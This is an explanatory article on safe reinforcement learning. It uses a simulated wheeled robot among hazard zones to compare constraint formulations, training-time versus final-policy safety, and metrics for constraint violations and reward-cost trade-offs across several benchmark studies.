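# Safety during reinforcement learning: how constraint violations change over training and what preventing them costs

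## Reinforcement learning with safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to surpass human players at Go and to control complicated robots. Because the program learns by trial and error, it will do some harmful things before it has learned to avoid them. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) describe its aims as achieving high reward and respecting safety limits, both while the program learns and after it is deployed.

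### A robot among hazard zones

The example throughout is Car, a small wheeled robot from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated test environments that the AI company OpenAI released in November 2019. Car has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it must coordinate both motors even to drive straight ahead. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its task. The robot earns reward for moving towards a goal circle and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Hazard zones are scattered over the floor as circles that the robot can drive through but should not. At every time step, the environment records a cost, separate from the reward, of 1 if the robot is in a hazard zone and 0 if it is not. The layout changes at random between attempts, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised route.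 *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to the collection that keeps the same robot, goals and hazard zones.

The robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. Here the policy is a neural network that gives probabilities for actions, so the robot may act differently in the same situation. An episode is one attempt at the task, and lasts 1,000 time steps in the experiments of Ray and colleagues. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Exploration means trying actions whose results are still unknown. At the start of training, the network's settings are random, so nearly everything the robot does is exploration, and it crosses hazard zones because no cost has yet shaped its behaviour.

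Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the robot gathers 30,000 steps of experience, or 30 episodes, and an algorithm uses them to adjust the network, producing a slightly different policy. Ray and colleagues trained for ten million steps, or about 330 rounds. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. A training curve plots average return, or average cost per episode, against the amount of training.

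### The constrained problem

Ray and colleagues propose that the field adopt one mathematical form for problems of this kind, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the robot got there. Let π stand for a policy, and r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t of an episode with T steps. The expected return and the expected cost are

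J_r(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T] and J_c(π) = E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T],

where E is the average over everything random: the layout, the physics and the policy's own choices. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget, which a person chooses. Ray and colleagues set it to 25, so the robot may spend an average of at most 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazard zones. A policy is feasible if its true expected cost is within the budget. Many papers multiply later rewards and costs by a shrinking discount factor. The problem keeps the same form, but d is no longer a simple count of unsafe steps per episode.

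A simpler design would subtract a fixed fine from the reward for every unsafe step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the collection, illustrates the problem with this design using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can check beforehand what level of safety a given fine will produce. Too small a fine leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may prevent the robot from learning anything.

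Under such a budget, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the robot has a fast route that involves 50 unsafe steps per episode and a slow one that involves none. If the budget is 25, always taking the fast route exceeds it, and always taking the slow one leaves it unused. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode to pick the route gives an expected 25 unsafe steps per episode, exactly the budget, and more reward than always taking the slow route. Kushwaha and colleagues note that in CMDPs generally, an optimal policy sometimes mixes actions to meet a limit exactly.

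The constraint also covers only what the cost function counts. The easier version of the robot's task also has a fragile vase on the floor, but knocking it over adds nothing to the cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still break the vase every time. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that people can teach a program costs by the same methods as rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" transfers between tasks better than a reward does.

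### Three kinds of constraint

A cap on expected total cost is one way to formulate a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, and three of them show the main differences.

With a limit on expected total cost, J_c(π) ≤ d, the robot may enter hazard zones as long as the average cost over episodes is at most d. A single episode can cost far more than d if the cost of other episodes is low enough to offset it.

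A chance constraint limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode, for instance to 5%. The robot must then stay out of every zone throughout 95 episodes out of 100. In the other five, the constraint does not limit how long the robot spends in a zone, since one step counts the same as five hundred.

The strictest form requires the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with probability 1. For the robot, this means never touching a hazard zone. Wachi and colleagues connect this form with planetary exploration and medical treatment. Kushwaha and colleagues connect it with the torque limits of robot joints, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage.

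The table applies the three constraints to three invented patterns of behaviour.

| Behaviour over 100 episodes | Expected cost at most 25 | Entry in at most 5% of episodes | No entry at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in a zone in every episode | met (25) | broken (100%) | broken |
| 500 steps in a zone in 5 episodes, none in the other 95 | met (25) | met (5%) | broken |
| 800 steps in a zone in 4 episodes, none in the other 96 | broken (32) | met (4%) | broken |

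Neither of the first two constraints implies the other at these settings. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and add that a suitably chosen cost can still enforce a chance constraint. This is possible because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues. With a budget of 25, the inequality gives no useful bound, because a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee the 5% limit this way, the designer would have to set d = 0.05, or one unsafe step in twenty episodes on average. A budget this small can rule out many acceptable policies. The behaviour in the second row, for example, meets the 5% limit but would exceed that budget by a factor of 500.

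The choice of constraint determines what counts as a violation. A policy violates a budget constraint when its expected cost exceeds the budget d. A single step in a hazard zone is therefore not a violation in itself, though it is one under a constraint that applies to every step.

### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

Each of the three constraints applies to a single fixed policy, but training produces hundreds of policies, and the CMDP doesn't specify which of them must comply. Final-policy safety requires only the last policy to comply. Training-time safety concerns how few and how mild the violations are during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states the strict version of training-time safety as J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy used in episode n. Under this formulation, the robot may earn poor reward while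 it learns but may not behave unsafely.

The wheeled robot's final policy can be safe even if the robot was unsafe during training. Suppose it trains for 10,000 episodes, spending an average of 60 steps per episode in hazard zones for the first 2,000 episodes and 20 after that. The final policy is within the budget of 25 steps per episode, but the robot spent 120,000 steps in hazard zones during the first 2,000 episodes, when the budget allowed 50,000.

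Training can also satisfy the constraint almost throughout and still produce an unsafe final policy. Suppose the robot hardly moves at first, so its expected cost is near zero. Each update makes it less cautious, and the expected cost rises to 24, then to 31 after the last update. Only the final policy exceeds the limit, but that is the policy that goes into use. More commonly, the same result comes from using a safety filter, a component that checks each motor command and replaces it if it could lead into a hazard zone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that such filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training. But safety then depends on the filter as well as the policy. If an engineer removes the filter, the network may drive the robot straight through a hazard zone, because it never received a cost for doing so.

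Safety during training is harder to obtain than safety in the final policy. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, most theoretical results concern the final policy, and guarantees for intermediate policies usually require something more, such as a safe policy to start from. Ray and colleagues explain that standard algorithms that neither model the environment nor store old experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Their benchmark therefore scores the final policy separately from the cost over all of training.

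### Whether violations in a simulator matter

The 120,000 unsafe steps hurt nobody, because the hazard zones are circles on a simulated floor. Ray and colleagues say that unsafe exploration is usually not a concern when all training happens in a simulator. On this view, unsafe steps during training don't matter if the finished policy is safe. Current practice gives this view some support. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training on the machines, so any falls or crashes during learning were simulated. *SafeExplorer* (2026) aims to make training safer for physical robots and reports fewer falls during training, but it also measured those falls only in simulation.

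Some robots do learn on real hardware, however. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a four-legged robot from parts costing about 2,200 dollars. It learned to walk from scratch in roughly an hour of physical experience with either of two different algorithms. They designed it for easy repair because exploration wears the machine out. Mistakes can be more serious with stronger robots. *SLAC* (2025) argues that a robot which learns its movements through exploration alone, before it has a particular task, learns nothing about safety and can cause irreversible damage on real hardware. The method therefore penalizes large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force during a first stage in simulation, before the robot starts to learn in the real world. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes constraints and protective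 filters as established ways to keep hardware safe during real-world learning, and itself relies on simple geometric rules. These cases answer the objection for the machines concerned, but they do not show that such training is common. In 2019 Ray and colleagues expected the difficulty of simulating people and other complex surroundings to push training into the real world, but in 2026 Lupu and colleagues still describe research as based mainly in simulation.

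That difficulty remains. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) observes that every simulator is an approximation and that the gap between simulation and reality consists of many smaller gaps. For example, the simulated wheels may grip better than the real ones, so the real robot slides into a zone that the simulated robot would have stayed out of. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which the simulator's test of success is wrong. A robot pushes a part to the correct depth and the simulator counts a success, though the part would not hold in a real fixture. An imperfect simulator is mostly a reason to distrust the measured safety of the final policy. But if engineers respond by letting the robot keep learning in the real world, safety during training matters too, because its further mistakes would happen on a physical robot.

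Learning after deployment weakens the objection further, because the objection assumes a final policy and there no longer is one. Lupu and colleagues distinguish what designers can build in beforehand from what a robot can learn only in use, such as the effects of an overheating motor. If a robot keeps adapting in a warehouse, each new policy goes into service immediately, and a bad update endangers anyone nearby. Wendl and colleagues require safety in every episode with this setting in mind, and they tested their method on physical hardware as well as in simulation.

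Even when someone trains entirely in simulation and then stops for good, the intermediate policies may indicate how far to trust the last one. Suppose two training runs both end with a cost of 20. In the first, the last fifty checkpoints all had costs between 18 and 22. In the second, they swung between 5 and 60, so the run would have ended in a violation had it stopped a little earlier or later. Ray and colleagues remark that a run with large oscillations is clearly less desirable than a steady one with the same average cost, because it is unstable. They do not test whether an unstable run predicts a final policy that fails in use, so the argument is plausible but not yet supported by measurements.

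## Measuring violations over a whole training run

A training run produces a series of costs, one for each policy along the way. To compare two runs, researchers reduce each series to a single number, which they can do in several ways. Different metrics can rank the same two runs differently, so a claim that one algorithm trains more safely than another depends on the metric used.

Three invented runs of the wheeled robot show the differences. The cost budget d is 25 in each, and the table gives the average cost per episode at six equally spaced checkpoints. For simplicity, each checkpoint stands for a sixth of all training steps, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

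| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 60 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Run B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Run C | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |

Run A starts with large violations and then settles within the budget. Run B stays slightly over the budget until the last checkpoint, and run C swings between 45 and 5. All three finish within the budget, so each would pass a test of its final policy.

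### Cost rate and signed average

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which divides all the cost of training by the number of steps:

ρ_c = total cost / total steps.

The wheeled robot's cost rate is the share of training steps it spends in a hazard zone. A budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. Run A has a rate of 0.031, run B 0.028 and run C exactly 0.025.

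Ray and colleagues want a measure of training-time safety to cover everything the agent does during training, not only separate test episodes. They prefer the rate to the total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They concede that the rate can hide bad behaviour at the start of a run if the run is much longer. If run A continued for six more checkpoints at a cost of 20, its rate would fall from 0.031 to 0.025, although the robot would have done as much damage early on.

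"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared algorithms on 18 environments, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores costs, as the reference. A version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on each unit of cost had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate on average. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every update within the cost limit, had about 65% of PPO's rate. These figures measure how much unsafe behaviour occurred, but not whether it happened mostly early in training or kept returning later.

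The signed average violation is closely related. It takes the difference between cost and budget at each of K checkpoints and averages the differences:

S = [(C_1 − d) + (C_2 − d) + … + (C_K − d)] / K,

where C_k is the average cost per episode at checkpoint k. The result is 5.8 for run A, 3.3 for run B and 0 for run C. When all episodes have the same length, the signed average is the cost rate in different units. Here S = 1,000 × ρ_c − 25.

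Run C scores zero because each checkpoint at 5, which is 20 below the budget, cancels a checkpoint at 45, which is 20 above it. Yet half of the policies in run C are at almost twice the budget. A signed average can therefore be zero or negative in a run with many violations, even though a robot's careful driving one week does not undo the injuries it caused by hitting people the week before.

### Counting only the excess

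Cumulative violation removes the cancellation by giving no credit for cost below the budget. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define a normalised version:

CumViol = 1 / [d (T_1 − T_0)] × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt, with t running from T_0 to T_1.

C(t) is the average episode cost after t steps of training, d is the cost budget, and the measured period runs from T_0 to T_1. The term max(C(t) − d, 0) is the excess when the cost is above the budget and zero otherwise. Integrating this term over the period, then dividing by the period's length and by d, gives the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget.

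With equally spaced checkpoints, the integral becomes a sum:

- Run A: (35 + 15) / (6 × 25) = 0.33
- Run B: (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / (6 × 25) = 0.17
- Run C: (20 + 20 + 20) / (6 × 25) = 0.40

Run C had the best cost rate of the three runs but has the worst cumulative violation. Ray and colleagues would object to this ranking, and Run C does have the fewest unsafe steps. They argue that a measure should include all cost, not just the part above the threshold, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Cumulative violation also gives a score of zero both to a run whose cost is always 25 and to one whose cost is always 0, although the robot stays out of the hazard zones only in the second.

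The disagreement is about what the budget means. If every unsafe step does the same harm whenever it happens, the cost rate is the better measure because it tracks total cost. If the budget is a limit that each policy must respect while it is in use, cumulative violation is better, because a later policy that stays under the limit cannot make up for an earlier one that exceeded it. Both measures can be calculated from the same data, so reporting both requires no extra data collection.

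Despite its name, CumViol is an average over training, so a long safe ending dilutes early violations just as it does in the cost rate. With the six extra checkpoints at 20, run A's score would halve from 0.33 to 0.17. Dividing by the budget d makes tasks comparable, but the score is undefined when d is zero, the natural budget for a rule the robot must never break.

Cancellation can also occur when researchers average several runs. For example, run C and a second run with the opposite pattern (5, 45, 5, 45, 5, 45) each have a cumulative violation of 0.40, but averaging their cost curves first gives a flat line at 25, with a cumulative violation of zero. Computing the excess within each run before averaging over runs avoids this problem.

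### Violations that final scores miss

CRAX is a benchmark that simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor. On three shared tasks, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. This speed let Tomilin and colleagues train each method on each task with ten random seeds, for 500 million steps per run, whereas Ray and colleagues had trained the wheeled robot for ten million. The limit on constraint cost was again 25 per episode, and the software logged this cost for training episodes every million steps, which gives about 500 points per run.

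For the training-time analysis, Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest level of each of eight tasks. PPOLag is PPO with a cost multiplier. PPOPID adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller intended to reduce overshooting. P3O raises a penalty on cost while the policy is over budget, and FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy.

P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the budget, except Point Circle, in which a simple robot orbits a fixed point without leaving a permitted area. It also learned fastest on average. PPOPID had less cumulative violation than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded the budget. Their scores at the end of training are similar, so they don't show this difference.

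The clearest gap between training and final safety appears in Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated two-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit of 1.41 metres per second. PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all broke the budget during training. All four methods met it at the end:

| Method | Budget broken during training? | Final cost (budget 25) | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
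| PPOPID | yes | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | yes | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| FOCOPS | no | 3.1 | 228 |

P3O's average overshoot on this task was larger than the budget, so its CumViol was above 1. If every episode ran to the 2,000-step limit, 500 million steps would make 250,000 episodes, and an average excess of 25 per episode would total more than six million units of cost. P3O's final cost of 19.3 does not reflect this excess.

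FOCOPS is the exception because its humanoid hardly moved and so had little opportunity to break the speed limit. Its reward was less than a tenth of PPOLag's, and Tomilin and colleagues report that it barely learned the task. CRPO, which they left out of the training-time comparison, missed the budget at the end of training, with a final cost of 29.0.

A method can also score zero because the task is easy. No method ever exceeded the budget on Humanoid Height, where the robot has to stay below a low ceiling, or on Walker Pathway, where it has to step around hazards. But plain PPO, which ignores costs, also finished within the budget on both, at 20.2 and 15.0, so those zeros are not evidence that the safety methods worked. By contrast, all four methods noticeably exceeded the budget on Point Circle and on Point Push, where the robot pushes a block past hazards to a goal.

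### How often violations occur and how long they last

An operator may care less about the size of the overshoot than about how often it happens or how long it lasts. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) measure both. They divide training into epochs of a fixed number of steps and call an epoch safe if its average episode cost is at or below the budget.

Violation frequency is the fraction of epochs that are not safe:

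VF = number of epochs with C_k > d / number of epochs.

Time to safety is the number of epochs it takes to recover from a violation. If a violation begins at epoch s and the cost first returns to within the budget at epoch s′, the time to safety is s′ − s. Belouadah and colleagues average this over all violations in a run.

The table applies all the metrics so far to the three invented runs, with checkpoints in place of epochs.

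| Metric (lower is safer) | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.031 | 0.028 | **0.025** |
| Signed average violation | 5.8 | 3.3 | **0** |
| Normalised cumulative violation | 0.33 | **0.17** | 0.40 |
| Violation frequency | **2/6** | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| Mean time to safety | 2 | 5 | **1** |

Each run is the safest by at least one metric and the least safe by at least one other. Violation frequency does not depend on size, so a cost of 30 counts as much as a cost of 60. Run B looks worst by this metric because it violates the limit at five of six checkpoints, though each violation is small. Cumulative violation multiplies size by duration, and run B's five small excesses add up to 25, against 50 for run A. Time to safety does not depend on the size of a violation or on how soon the next one follows. Run C looks best by this metric because each of its violations ends at the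 next checkpoint, even though another begins right after.

Both metrics also depend on which checkpoints and violations are counted. Belouadah and colleagues count violation frequency only after the first 30% of training. Applying roughly the same rule to run A, by dropping its first two checkpoints, removes its two worst policies and gives it a frequency of zero. The resulting figure describes the stability of later training, but an engineer whose robot learns on real hardware would need the full count. A violation that lasts until training stops has no recovery time, so a mean recovery time that excludes such violations would favour runs that never recover.

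Belouadah and colleagues introduced these metrics to test a new method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO). When the policy is over budget, CSPO adds a correction scaled by how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network. They trained it and its competitors on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each. On the wheeled robot's goal task, CSPO took an average of 4.2 epochs (about 84,000 steps) to return to the budget, compared with 7.2 for PPO with a multiplier and 39.5 for FOCOPS. The FOCOPS runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42.7 epochs.

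CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks. APPO, which combines a multiplier with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, was faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, where a simulated body has to move forward below a speed limit. The gap was largest on HalfCheetah, where APPO took 3.2 epochs and CSPO took 8.2. Belouadah and colleagues say CSPO recovered more slowly because it is designed to be cautious where the cost is very sensitive to changes in the policy. On Ant, CSPO took 5.3 epochs to recover from violations in the most sensitive regions and 3.6 in the least sensitive.

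In the Humanoid results, as in the invented runs, the ranking depends on whether methods are compared by recovery time or by violation frequency. APPO ranks first by recovery time, at 4.2 epochs on average, but had about 135 violations per run. CUP, which corrects each update by projecting it back towards the safe policies, took 6.3 epochs to recover but ranks first by frequency, with only 36 violations per run. These counts must refer to unsafe epochs rather than separate violations, because several of them, multiplied by the mean recovery time, exceed the 500 epochs of a run.

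Belouadah and colleagues add a third metric, reward preservation, which divides the return after a recovery by the return before it. Most values are close to 1, so recoveries usually reduced the return only slightly, and the methods differ on only a few tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier kept 82% of its return and CSPO kept all of it. The ratio is hard to interpret when returns are near zero or negative. For example, a fall from −1 to −2 gives a ratio of 2, the same as a doubling of a positive return. Returns were close to this range on CarButton, in which the wheeled robot presses buttons. The best return within the budget was 0.70, and one method ended at −1.36.

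### One average, very different episodes

The cost rate is an average, and every other metric so far is calculated from the average cost at a checkpoint. Averages do not show how cost is spread over episodes. A robot that spends 25 steps in hazard zones in every episode has the same average cost as one that spends 500 steps there in one episode out of 20 and none in the others, so no metric in the table distinguishes them.

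A tail average, technically called conditional value at risk (CVaR), can distinguish the two robots because it averages only the highest-cost fraction of episodes. For the highest-cost 5%, the average is 25 for the robot with a steady cost and 500 for the other.

In practice, an average cost can hide large differences between episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, tested final policies trained with CPO on a navigation task with a cost budget of 25. The average cost was 42.6 per episode, and the half of the episodes with the highest costs averaged 85.2. Since 85.2 is exactly twice 42.6, the other half must have had zero cost.

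The order of events within an episode can also matter. Twenty-five unsafe steps might be 25 brief touches of a zone's edge or one long drive through the middle. Eckel and colleagues consider the long drive worse because prolonged violations do more harm and the agent learns less from them about where the boundary lies. They propose measuring prolonged violations with the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

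The calculation starts from the batch of episodes D that an algorithm collects between two updates. For each episode τ in the batch, let m_τ be the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and l_τ the length of the episode. Then

MCC_D = the largest value of m_τ / l_τ in the batch, and EMCC = E[MCC_D],

where the average E is over the batches of a training period. In a 1,000-step episode, 25 unsafe steps in a row give 0.025, and 25 separate touches give 0.001. Eckel and colleagues compute EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour at the end cannot offset dangerous behaviour at the beginning. Within each third they average only the highest tenth of the batch values. A score of 0.5 then means that in the worst batches, the worst episode contained an unsafe stretch lasting about half the episode.

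Eckel and colleagues applied the EMCC metric to five algorithms on seven tasks, with three seeds each. Four of the tasks were levels of Circle2D, a small test environment of their own in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. They report that EMCC falls over training for the two on-policy algorithms, which learn only from episodes gathered with the current policy, and conclude that the most dangerous exploration happens early. Their figures support this in 11 of the 14 combinations of these two algorithms with the seven tasks. In the other three, EMCC was higher in the last third of training than in the first. The three off-policy algorithms, which also reuse stored experience from older policies, showed no clear trend. On Hopper, EMCC for one of them rose from 0.61 in the first third to 0.97 in the last.

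The hardest level of Circle2D gives the best case for the new metric. CPO and an off-policy algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but very different EMCC:

| | First third | Middle third | Last third | Final cost (budget 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

WCSAC kept making long incursions into the forbidden circle until late in training, while CPO's became shorter. The cost rate does not show this difference. However, the last column shows that WCSAC ended with a safe policy and CPO ended over the budget, so milder exploration did not lead to a safer final policy here.

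Comparisons between on-policy and off-policy algorithms need care because the on-policy algorithms collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy ones collected only one. The largest of ten values tends to be higher than one value picked at random, which makes the on-policy algorithms look more dangerous than they are. If the episodes in a batch of ten are independent, the highest tenth of the batch values reflects roughly the worst 1% of episodes, compared with the worst 10% for a batch of one. CPO, which is on-policy, still scored lower than the off-policy WCSAC, so the difference in batch size does not explain that result.

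Another of the study's comparisons, on Hopper, is less secure. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so an early fall leaves little time to accumulate cost. A robot that falls after 100 steps, 20 of them unsafe, has an episode cost of 20 and meets a budget of 25, though it was unsafe a fifth of the time. Eckel and colleagues found that TRPO-Lag, an on-policy algorithm with a cost multiplier, had low episode costs early in training partly because its episodes were short. Its EMCC in the first third of training was 0.85, against 0.76 for the off-policy algorithm SAC-LB, and they conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely. EMCC and the cost rate both divide by episode length, which is the right correction for early falls. But the gap of 0.09 is small enough that the difference in batch size could explain it.

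A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On the three Circle2D levels where the agent can enter the forbidden circle, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC late in training, at around 0.2, because it ignored the constraint and took the shortest path through the circle. Its final cost was about 9 per episode, above the budget of 5. Nine consecutive unsafe steps, divided by the maximum episode length of 50, give an EMCC of 0.18. EMCC doesn't take the budget into account, and it measures only the longest unsafe stretch, so it misses repeated violations. A wheeled robot that makes fifty ten-step trips through hazard zones has a cost of 500 and an EMCC of 0.010, lower than the 0.025 of a robot that makes one 25-step trip. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. They take a steady EMCC and a steady cost above the budget to mean that the algorithm has stopped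 exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

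## Measuring how much learning is given up for safety

A robot can avoid every violation by standing still, and the humanoid that FOCOPS trained came close to doing so. Violation metrics therefore need to be read alongside a measure of reward. Two trade-offs between reward and safety are easy to confuse. The first is how much reward the final policy loses by keeping its cost low. The second is how much more slowly a robot learns if it commits fewer violations during training.

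Suppose two methods both produce a final policy with a reward of 20 and a cost of 20. One takes a million training steps, 50,000 of them in hazard zones. The other takes five million steps, but only 10,000 of them in hazard zones. Since the final policies perform equally well, the methods differ only in the second trade-off.

### The Pareto frontier

A graph can compare finished policies by plotting each as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto frontier as the set of policies that no other policy equals or beats on every objective. On the frontier, the wheeled robot can earn more reward only by spending more time in hazard zones. The best feasible policy for a budget d is the highest point at a cost of d or less, so the frontier gives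 the best achievable reward for every budget.

To trace the frontier, researchers train many policies, each with a different fixed value of the cost multiplier λ. Training then maximises

J_r(π) − λ J_c(π),

so each unsafe step costs λ points of reward. A small λ produces a fast, careless robot and a large λ a slow, careful one. Where the frontier is smooth, its slope at the resulting policy equals λ. A small move along the frontier that adds ΔC of cost and ΔR of reward changes the sum by ΔR − λΔC, and at the maximum this change is zero. The multiplier is therefore the reward that one more permitted unsafe step would bring.

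A sweep over the penalty weight λ can miss policies. Suppose a slow route has a reward of 10 and no unsafe steps, and a fast route has a reward of 30 and 50 unsafe steps. The slow route scores 10 and the fast route scores 30 − 50λ, so the fast route scores higher when λ is below 0.4 and the slow route when λ is above 0.4. A middle route with a reward of 15 and 25 unsafe steps never scores highest, because it beats the slow route only when λ is below 0.2 and the fast route only when λ is above 0.6. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, in small test environments, a learning algorithm run with 11 different weightings missed solutions that, like the middle route, lay in dips in the frontier.

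Missing the middle route may not matter, because tossing a coin between the slow and fast routes earns 20 at a cost of 25, which is better than the middle route. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a general version of this result: if every stationary policy is allowed, the achievable combinations form a convex set, so the frontier has no dips and a sweep can find all of it. But the sweep still gives poor control over cost. In the example, all mixtures of the two routes tie at λ = 0.4, and the slightest change in λ sends training to a cost of 0 or 50. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, tried penalties of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the easiest level of each task. These produced a wide range of trade-offs, but a fixed penalty offered no way to meet a budget chosen in advance.

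### Frontiers for eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues traced the frontier between reward and cost for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025, revised March 2026). Four tasks use the simple Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and the other four are speed-limit tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run, and averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training. Including the comparisons with automatic updates, the study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours, which may explain why papers rarely report a frontier.

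The frontiers differ in shape:

- On Point Circle, reward rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off, so a looser budget gains little.
- On Point Button, the frontier is nearly straight, so each permitted unsafe step is worth about the same at any budget.
- On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper curve is suspect, because if every run had found the best policy for a constant penalty on cost, the frontier could only flatten as cost rises. Some runs may have stopped short of the best policy. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the effects of reward and cost on each update so that λ = 1 would weigh them equally on every task, so the penalty for an unsafe step could drift within a run. They also smoothed the curves over seeds that varied widely, which they suggest caused another irregularity on Hopper.

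Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying a task's rewards by ten would make its frontier ten times steeper without making the safety requirement stricter. The speed-limit tasks generally have steeper frontiers, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to scale, since returns on these tasks run into the thousands, though they also call the tasks' constraints more restrictive.

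### How close automatic updates come

In practice, most algorithms adjust λ during training instead of fixing it. Spoor and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, gradient ascent and a PID controller, the kind of feedback controller used in PPOPID. Gradient ascent raises λ while cost is over the budget and lowers it otherwise. The PID controller also reacts to the current size of the violation. They compared both methods with the fixed λ their sweep had selected for each budget. Each Point task was tested with budgets of 10 and 25, and each speed-limit task with budgets of 25 and 400. The table gives the result counts across all 16 combinations.

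| Multiplier | Average cost within budget | Highest reward among methods within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ from the sweep | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID controller | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, Point Goal with a budget of 25, all three exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues report that the automatic methods came close to the frontier but that neither was consistently better. The ranking changed with the budget. Of the four Point tasks, gradient ascent did best on three at a budget of 10, and the PID controller did best on three at 25. A benchmark that tests a single budget could therefore favour either method by accident. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two budgets, one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part, for example 15 and 40 on Point Goal.

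The fixed multiplier was meant to be the reference, but it exceeded the budget in seven cases and left much of it unused in others. On Point Circle with a budget of 25, its average cost was 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing. Results on the same task also cast doubt on where the frontier is steep. With a budget of 10, the three methods earned rewards of 41 to 43 at costs between 4 and 10, close to the 42 to 46 they earned with a budget of 25. If reward fell steeply below a cost of 20, the rewards under the two budgets should have differed much more.

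In Point Goal with gradient ascent, lowering the limit on unsafe steps from 25 to 10 reduced the average number of unsafe steps from 25.5 to 9.1 and the reward from 22.8 to 6.6, a 71% loss. The robot gave up about one point of reward for each unsafe step it avoided.

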